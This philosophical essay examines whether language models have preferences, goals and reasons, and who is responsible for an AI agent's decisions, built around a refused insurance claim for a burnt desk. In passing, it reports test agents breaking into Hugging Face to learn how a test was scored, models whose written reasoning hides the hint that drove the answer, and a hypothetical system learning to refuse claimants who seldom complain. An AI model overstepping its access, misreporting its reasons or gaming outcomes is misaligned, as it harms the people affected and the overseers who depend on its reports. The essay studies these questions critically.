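If a model has lasting preferences, they should show when it compares the same outcomes in many different pairings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models this way. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

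They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some wavering, and looked for the values that best fitted the choices. The probability that the language model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps come closer to 100%. For example, if "The owner of a burnt desk receives £1,200" has μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, and "An insurer saves £1,200" has μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, the gap is 0.6 and the square root is 1. Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so the language model should choose the owner's payment about 73% of the time.

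A model with no ranking would often have circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to ten dollars, and the ten dollars to the kayak. Choosing at random would produce such cycles in a quarter of all trios. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that the largest models produce them in less than 1%. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In the larger models, a linear probe could predict the utilities from internal activity almost as well as the fitted values could. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

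Coherence alone doesn't support that conclusion. A program that always chose the longer sentence would never make circular choices, yet it would have no goal. The museum question is better evidence because the ranking carries over to a different kind of question, but naming a painting is very different from trying to save one.

The most disturbing result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The figure comes from a curve for the utility of *N* lives of each nationality:

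U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

If two nationalities have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. A low *a* means that the model hardly distinguishes one life from ten, so a high exchange rate may be due as much to indifference about numbers as to favouritism. For example, with an invented *a* of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 between the *b* values gives a rate of ten to one. With the spreads from the desk example, a model with that gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life 59% of the time, which is a much weaker bias than "ten lives for one" suggests.

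### Preferences that change with the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the form of the question affected the utilities of two of the models. They translated the question into other languages, added typos, relabelled the options and put long extracts from software projects before it. The utilities stayed much the same. Other researchers have made different changes and found less stability.

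*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by noting that a model without a clear preference tends to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Because they averaged over both orders, such answers cancel out and count as indifference. This works only if models express indifference that way. Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

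*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in moral dilemmas. When the models were asked which of two values mattered more and could answer neutrally, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Allowing neutral answers to these abstract questions raised the correlation between the two rankings for one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because only its firmer preferences remained. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

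That fall is weak evidence that the models have no preferences, because Mahajan and colleagues left out the neutral answers and ranked the values on the rest. "It depends" is also a sensible answer to the question of whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. Answer length makes a difference too. According to *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), the values inferred from a model's short answers correlate only weakly with those inferred from its long ones.

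A model's choices seem to depend more on the task it is doing than on the exact wording of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. In an experiment on which countries the models favoured, changing the task made a significant difference to Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%.

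The researchers then used the models' choices between 50 outcomes to estimate how much they valued each one. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two. But on average 61% of the outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least two of the tasks, and a model's exchange rate between money and a human life was typically almost twice as high in the task where it was highest as in the task where it was lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

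A writer who adapts to her readers would also produce shifts like these. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the models' preferences changed or only the models' guesses about what the user expected. If only the guesses changed, Goldstein and Levinstein may be right that the models have a steady underlying goal of pleasing the user. But the fitted utilities would then describe what the models guessed the user expected, and it would be a mistake to read them as the models' own values.

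### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

Someone who wants an outcome will usually work to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models do the same. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, which correctly predicted about 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the models that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a certain country. A panel of three language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

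| One prompt | The other prompt | How often the panel preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranked high | Promises an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises money for something harmful | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is what one would expect by chance. The others show that the models could have written better or worse, that the panel could tell the difference, and that a promise could affect the writing. So it is hard to attribute the missing effect to a flaw in the experiment.

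This result is still compatible with the models having goals. A conscientious claims handler takes as much care over the file of an owner she dislikes as over any other, and a model whose only goal was to do the task well would do the same. The models may also have given no weight to a sponsor they had no reason to think was real. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. Even so, their result is evidence against treating fitted utilities as a list of the models' goals.

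Models also differ from people when they can choose their own goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models a task in which the learner picks its own goals. People explored gradually, each in a different way. Most of the models either kept using one solution they had found or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model hardly differed. This similarity between runs is less striking than it sounds, because they share all their weights and so are more like one person on several days than like several people.

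### Goals over a long task

In most of these experiments, the model makes one choice or produces one piece of writing, which leaves it less room to pursue a goal than a game does. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the role of receiving the offer. This suggests that the model used its experience of one role when it played the other.

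Working for hours tests whether an agent's goal is stable, because every file it opens and every error message it receives changes its prompt. If small changes always sent it in a new direction, it would never finish. The long research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help therefore suggest that a goal can survive many such changes. Coding agents also often write out a plan and then follow it. This supports the idea that a single session can contain an agent with a goal, but it is little evidence about whether the next session would contain the same one. Failures would also be worth studying, since an agent that forgets its goal fails differently from one that keeps trying and runs out of ideas.

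Goldstein and Levinstein list three features of these agents that make it harder to ascribe goals to them. One is that users set the goals, so an agent that seems to want working software may only be following an instruction to produce it. As List and Butlin argued, a goal that comes from outside can still be the agent's own. But a handler has other goals that she keeps when her employer's instructions stop, and it is much less clear that the agent has any such goals.

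Agents also have little lasting memory, and many start each session with no memory of earlier ones, which limits how long a goal can last. But a person who forgot everything overnight could still have a goal for the afternoon, such as mending a desk. Files like those of sami, the agent that sold its essays, can also carry a goal from one session to the next. Whether such a goal belongs to the agent or is just another instruction depends partly on whether the agent ever revises it.

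The remaining feature, and the most serious, is that the sources of an agent's behaviour may conflict. These include its first training on text, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Suppose the insurer tells the agent to close files quickly, its training inclines it to be thorough, and the desk's owner asks it to wait for her photographs. Whether it waits may depend on which of these the latest message makes most prominent. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods give models tendencies that vary with the prompt, but no ability to deliberate about which norms to follow. People have conflicting motives too, but a handler who notices the conflict can settle it and stick to the result. Researchers could test whether an agent also settles such conflicts the same way each time.

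People sometimes have to ascribe goals to AI agents before philosophers have agreed on whether the agents have any. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and inferred that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. This inference helps explain what the agents did, but it doesn't establish that the motive was a lasting goal or a state inside them.

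### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Investigators would also ask a human suspect for her reasons. An AI agent will give reasons when asked, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. But it is hard to find out whether these reasons produced the behaviour.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a small but clear case in which a model's goal for the end of a line shaped the words before it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line was about seeing a carrot and ended with "grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". Activity that represented "rabbit" appeared before the model had written the first word of that line, not just when it needed a rhyme at the end. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

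The model had therefore picked a possible ending and chosen the words before it to fit. This is a form of planning, which some philosophers count as a mark of acting for reasons, and it shows that a system can produce one word at a time and still look ahead. But the plan covered only one line, and this example does not show that the model would plan a letter to the desk's owner in the same way, or that it could explain its plan.

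The same research gives reason to doubt the explanations models give for their answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of its calculation estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit, which together gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned how to add and how people explain addition from different parts of its training, and nothing had forced the two to match.

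### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning more systematically in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, which suggests that it was not left out for brevity.

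Suppose somebody leaves a note in the desk file saying that head office would prefer to refuse this claim. The agent would otherwise have paid it, but now refuses and writes a careful page about what a sensible owner knows about crystal. Everything on the page could be true without being the reason the agent refused.

Written reasoning can still matter. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps for a long calculation. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, cut models' reasoning short or added a mistake to it, and checked whether the answer changed. It often changed on some tasks and rarely on others. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the rates may now be different. The tests still suggest that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without it.

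### Reports on internal states

A model could give its reasons accurately if it had some access to its own internal activity. Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, tested this in 2025. He recorded the activity that goes with a concept, injected it into a model during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. It could detect the concept before it had written anything related to it, so it was not just inferring the concept from its own words.

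In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model seems to have checked its earlier activity for something like an intention, but the experiment also shows how easily it can accept an intention that someone else put there.

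*Asymmetric Communication* mentions other studies in which models that had learned particular tendencies could describe them when asked. It still concludes that no behavioural evidence could show that a model is committed to a reason, because it treats commitment as a status that people confer. This may be correct about commitment, but whether a stated reason helped produce a choice is a causal question, which has an answer even if nobody can hold the model to that reason.

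### People who defend choices they never made

People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

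In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap defended a choice they had not made, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

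Similar errors occur with moral questions, which people tend to care about more than stockings or strangers' faces. In 2012 Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to a moral survey, and 69% of them accepted at least one of two reversed answers. Some argued at length for the opposite of what they had marked.

If people had to describe a reason accurately to count as acting on it, they would often fail. That does not make a model's explanations any more reliable, but it suggests that comparing them with people's explanations would be fairer. The insurer should ask whether the agent's stated reasons predict its verdicts better or worse than a handler's stated reasons predict the handler's verdicts. Comparing Claude's 25% with the results for photographs would not answer this, because the two experiments measured different things.

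A reason invented to explain one choice can also influence later ones. Johansson and colleagues later found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again. A model's written reasons could have a similar effect, since they become part of its input. If the agent notes that it paid for the desk because the damage was sudden, and reads the note before the next claim, suddenness may influence its decision on that claim even if it had no influence on the first.

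### Experiments that would settle the matter

To test whether an agent has a goal, researchers could give it a long task, then block the obvious route, reword the instructions halfway through, and offer an easier task on the side. If the agent kept pursuing the same end, it would have a goal for that session. To find out whether it had any goals beyond the user's, they could give it free time in many separate sessions. If it regularly spent that time warning customers about crystal bowls, even when this made it miss its targets, neither the user's instructions nor the circumstances of one session would explain the behavior. Training might explain where the goal came from, much as upbringing might explain a person's goals.

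To test a reason, they could start from what the agent says. If it says that it paid because the damage was sudden, they would change the file so that the damage was gradual, leave everything else alone, and run the claim again. They would separately remove something it had not mentioned, such as a note from head office in favour of paying. There are four possible results:

| Changing the stated reason | Changing the unstated factor | Likely explanation |
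|---|---|---|
| Changes the verdict | Does not | The stated reason did the work |
| Changes the verdict | Changes the verdict | The stated reason is part of the explanation |
| Does not | Changes the verdict | The agent invented the reason |
| Does not | Does not | Something else decided it, or either factor was enough |

In any single run, the agent might have changed its verdict even without the edit, so the researchers would repeat the test with many claims and several wordings. They would also change the model's internal representation of suddenness, in case the edited file gave it some other cue. Experienced handlers would work through the same files for comparison. The last row needs extra care, because a handler with two good reasons to pay will still pay when one is removed. To distinguish her from someone who invented both reasons, the researchers would have to remove both at once.

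## What each answer does to the concepts of mind, decision and responsibility

Suppose the insurer has run those experiments and found that its agent's verdicts depend on how sudden the damage was. The agent then refuses the claim for the burnt desk, on the ground that the groove may have taken weeks to form. No employee has seen the file. The owner writes back to ask who decided to reject her £1,200 claim. She wants to know whom to argue with, and whom to blame if the refusal was wrong.

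### Who refused the claim

The views give her different answers. The table applies each of them to her case:

| View | What the system did | Who or what decided to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | Computed a result, which he called deciding | Nobody chose this refusal; people chose the policy behind it |
| Smith | Reckoned | Nobody judged the claim |
| Schubbach, following Kant | Applied "accidental" without a further rule | The system reached the verdict; a person set the score needed for payment |
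| Searle | Handled symbols it did not understand | At most, the people who installed it |
| Dennett and List | Chose, if beliefs and goals best explain the refusal | The system |
| Dung | Acted, with a moderate degree of autonomy | The system in the thin sense; disputed in the full sense |
| Floridi | Acted without understanding | The system, though it intended nothing |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Carried out an operation that people had defined | People, when they defined it |
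| Keshet | Sampled words | Nobody in the machine; people and institutions remain responsible |

Anyone who says that the system did not decide has to say who did, if anyone. The obvious candidate is the manager who approved the system in January, but she had never heard of the desk. She decided how the insurer would handle claims in general, much as a parliament sets a speed limit without deciding to fine a particular driver. So on these views, the owner may have lost £1,200 without anyone deciding that she should. People can lose money that way, as they do when a vending machine is faulty, but customers expect an insurer to consider each claim.

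Anyone who says that the system decided has to say what follows from that. When a handler refuses a claim, the owner can normally assume that the handler understood her letter, had a reason, and will answer for the result. The word "decide" suggests all three because they usually occur together in people. The system may have some without the others, and it is unclear how our concepts apply in that case.

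### Four options for the concepts

One option is to keep the concepts as they are and deny that they apply to AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems have no meaningful agency, because their purposes come from outside, developers deliberately build in any randomness, and operators adjust a system that fails to serve its purpose. On this view, calling an AI system an agent only diverts attention from the companies and authorities that use it. The owner might welcome this, since the insurer could no longer write that "the system decided". The main difficulty is that defenders need a condition that people meet and AI systems don't, since the insurer also sets its human handlers' targets and retrains those who miss them. The paper limits part of its argument to the time before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people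 across most tasks), but a more capable system could still get its goals from its makers.

List prefers to extend the concepts to any system that meets his conditions. He points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) that we have already done this for firms and states. But a word applied to new things keeps its old associations. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a symposium report, records Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre's warning that calling AI systems agents may confuse people about responsibility and trust. An owner who reads that the system decided may conclude that no person is at fault. List can reply that this does not follow, since a manager who appoints a careless handler is not excused just because the handler made the decision.

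Floridi's "agency without intelligence" separates parts of a concept that used to go together. Lin similarly separates competence at tasks from agency, and recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably before asking what sort of agent it is. These distinctions fit the evidence well, but separating the parts may lose something valuable. We trust a claims handler's verdict partly because the handler has also read the letter and will have to defend the verdict. Once an insurer treats the verdict, the understanding and the responsibility as separate things, it can buy the verdict without the other two.

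The remaining option is to say that there is no fact about whether the system "really" decided, and to design better concepts, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. The definition of death is a precedent. Before ventilators, the heart and the brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so nobody needed to decide which one determined death. Once a ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped, doctors had to choose, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that such a patient was dead.

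*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) comes close to this position about AI, suggesting that "agent" may be a convenient way for people to interpret systems rather than something science needs. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose talk Facal also summarises, advises against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He suggests asking instead which of three kinds of agency matters for the question at hand: minimal agency, which is goal-directed; intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions; or rational agency, which adds the ability to revise these in light of reasons. This advice is useful even if the first question has an answer. Freire and colleagues propose the concept of an "agentic tool", a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and constraints. The term implies that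 the system acts, but not that it has humanlike intentions or moral responsibility.

A drawback of designing a concept is that somebody has to choose what it is for. The Harvard committee openly said that the old definition of death caused controversy over organs for transplant, and critics have asked ever since how far the need for organs shaped the new definition. An insurer would have its own preferences about what counts as its decision. A definition also can't settle a matter of fact, such as whether the system feels anything when it refuses a claim.

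### Whether deciding requires consciousness

Some philosophers think this fact about feeling settles whether the system decided. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some have argued that knowledge and desire require phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. If they are right, and deciding requires desires, then a system without experience decides nothing. MacBride reached a similar conclusion by arguing that only experience gives desires definite contents.

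List denies that deciding requires consciousness, because others can observe agency but not experience. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) mentions a stronger view, that referring to mental states at all is a shortcoming in a theory of agency, especially one meant to cover AI. Wanting to cover AI is a weak reason by itself to leave mental states out, because a correct theory may exclude AI.

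List thinks consciousness matters to a different question, whether something has rights for its own sake. He proposes that only something conscious, or at least potentially conscious, can have such rights. A university can own buildings because this helps it serve people, not because it would suffer without them. An AI system might likewise have legal rights, and even bear moral responsibility, without anyone needing to care about it for its own sake. If it turned out to be conscious, the owner would have the same complaint about her desk, but the insurer might have new duties towards the system.

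Companies provide a good argument for List's side. Suppose an insurer decided last year to stop covering boats. Few people think that the insurer has experiences beyond those of its staff, so if deciding requires consciousness, the insurer decided nothing. A defender of the requirement can answer that the directors are conscious and made the decision. This answer works only if a company never decides anything that its members did not decide.

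### Companies and states as agents

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's view can differ from the view of every member. Suppose the insurer may refuse a claim for carelessness only if the owner had received its safety leaflet, the damaged room contained an object of the kind the leaflet warns about, and the sunlight was strong and direct. Three handlers consider the desk:

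| | She had the leaflet | The bowl is the kind it warns about | The sunlight was strong and direct | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Handler B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Handler C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the panel follows its own answers |

Each handler would pay the claim, because each thinks a different condition for refusing it fails. But two of the three handlers accept each condition, so if the panel votes on the conditions and then applies the policy, the insurer refuses. If the panel votes directly on whether to refuse, the insurer pays, even though each of the three conditions for refusing has majority support. A group that wants to be consistent cannot always decide each question by a separate majority vote.

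The handlers consciously agreed to the procedure, but none of them consciously decided that this owner should get nothing. The directors' defender must therefore say either that nobody decided to refuse the claim, or that consciously deciding to follow a procedure counts as deciding its outcome. If it does, the manager who approved the AI system in January may have decided the desk claim after all.

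List and Pettit's case draws on social science as well as voting. Economists explain what firms do by their goals, and political scientists do the same for states. List argues that if we cannot explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for thinking it is one. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. List goes further and describes group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

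The comparison is limited because a company can act only when some of its members do, while an AI agent can run for hours without anyone doing anything. A company can also discuss its reasons because its staff can, and an AI system would need some other way to do so. List accepts both differences but thinks neither prevents an AI system from being an agent. The system's ability to run without people acting may even make its agency easier to separate from that of the people around it.

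### The responsibility gap

Group agents matter here because they sometimes do harm for which no individual seems responsible enough. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List and Pettit would hold both the company and its members responsible.

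Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create a similar shortfall. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because the user could not expect a candle to explode.

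A machine that learns after it leaves the factory does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, and later drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle experienced on Mars. Matthias also described a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the delay need not be a manufacturing fault. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible.

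He infers a lack of responsibility from unpredictability too quickly. Someone who keeps a tiger in a flat cannot predict whom it will bite, but she can foresee that it may bite someone, and she chose to keep it. List also doubts that unpredictability alone excuses makers and operators. If its model's weights no longer change, the insurer has more control than the lift's maker, because it can test the model on thousands of old claims before using it. It loses some of that control if the agent keeps notes that change how the agent handles later claims.

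Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the problem reduces to collective agency and the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, and so is not specific to AI. This fits much of the insurer case, where engineers, lawyers and managers all shaped the system. The argument is less convincing when all of them did their jobs properly.

Even then, a wrong refusal need not leave a gap. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap exists only if a merely minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who did the same would have been. A careful handler who misjudged such an odd claim would deserve little blame, so little blame is missing when the system makes the same mistake. But if the system has learned to refuse people who seldom complain, it is doing something for which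 a handler would deserve a great deal of blame. If nobody at the insurer intended this, and no reasonable check would have revealed it, Matthias's gap is real.

### Answering for a decision one did not make

A system can decide in the thin sense while people remain answerable, because selecting an option and answering for it are different roles. A newspaper editor, for example, answers for articles she did not write. According to List, people can be answerable for what an AI system does if they authorise its use, design it, or operate it knowingly and willingly. The insurer's manager did not refuse the claim, but she authorised the system, so the owner can fairly ask her why nobody checks refusals.

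*The Start Button Problem* (2025) considers a simpler basis for responsibility. In its example of an automated factory, the person who started the process is responsible for the product, because without that person there would have been no product. But the desk's owner started the claims process by sending her letter, and without it there would have been no refusal. Starting a process can make someone responsible only if she also had some authority over it. The insurer had that authority. It could have stopped the system at any time, it saved money by using the system, and the refusal went out in its name.

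List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if someone or something is fit to be held responsible. The system itself would qualify if it could make moral judgements about its options and respond to them, had the information to do so, and controlled its choices. Otherwise its legal representatives would take on responsibility. He also suggests strict liability as a possibility, which would make an owner or operator pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transferring responsibility works only if we already have good rules for holding groups responsible, in which case AI needs no special rules.

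The best objection to separating the two roles is that it can leave nobody to answer for a decision, even when someone pays compensation. The insurer can send the owner £1,200 and an apology, but nobody can tell her, "I refused your claim for this reason, and I was wrong." Naming an employee to take the blame may be unfair to that employee. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised this problem about autonomous weapons, where an officer might be blamed for attacks he could not control.

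The insurer can meet part of the objection by letting the owner appeal to a handler who has time to read the file and the power to pay. The handler then makes her own decision and can give her reasons for it. That corrects the refusal, but there is still no one to blame if the system had learned to refuse claims from people who seldom complain. Strict liability would compensate those people too, without making anyone guilty. A society that uses such systems may have to accept that some wrongs will be compensated even though no one is to blame for them.

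### What happens to human judgement

These arguments also apply to people. If using learned patterns is enough for judgement, a handler's thirty years of experience are only one way to acquire a skill that a network can learn in a week. If it is not enough, the handler who says that the damage "just looks sudden" may not be judging either, and nor may most people in most of their everyday thinking. Smith's defenders can accept this and treat judgement as a rare achievement, but they must then give up the simple contrast between people who judge and machines that do not. Sebo cautions against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want.

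*Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* poses a similar threat to human responsibility. Sripada accepts that a reinforcement learner can deliberate, plan and choose. But its reward function, which fixes what counts as success, has to exist before it can learn anything. A learner that gets its reward from cheese may take grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it cannot knowingly and competently choose grapes over cheese. Nor can it learn to value grapes more, because it measures everything it learns by the reward. Sripada concludes that a learner with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does. Adding a second reward function to select the first would only raise the same problem about the second.

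Sripada's argument implies that people are not truly responsible either if they are reinforcement learners, which he regards as an open question. He argues that even when people seem to change what they value, as when a man who never liked football comes to love a team, the new attachment grows from something innate, such as the man's pleasure in his father's company. List would reject the argument at an earlier step, because he does not think free will requires control over everything that shaped one's goals. Either way, the argument gives no reason to excuse the machine and blame the handler unless people learn in an importantly different way.

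A skill does not lose its value because something else acquires it. People still admire good chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades. Smith instead feared that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect it of each other. Freire and colleagues use "mechanomorphism" to mean attributing machine-like properties to things that are not machines, and argue that people who see machines as human may come to see one another as machines.

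What employers measure can move in the opposite direction from what people admire. This weakens an apparent objection to Smith from the history of mental arithmetic, that people thought less of calculation once machines could do it. Suppose the insurer scores its handlers by claims settled per hour and by agreement with the system. One handler telephones the desk's owner, learns that the bowl was a present that had stood there for one day, and overturns the refusal. She has judged well, but her score falls because the claim took longer and she disagreed with the system. If the insurer promotes people by that score, it will soon have fewer handlers who make such calls, whatever its managers believe about human judgement.

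The owner may change too. At the symposium that Facal reports on, the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel described "agentic distrust", the suspicion that the other party is not a genuine agent. He drew on P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a participant, who can explain and apologise, and treating them as an object to manage. If machines write most insurers' letters, an owner might assume that a letter a handler spent an hour on also came from a machine, and never write back to argue.
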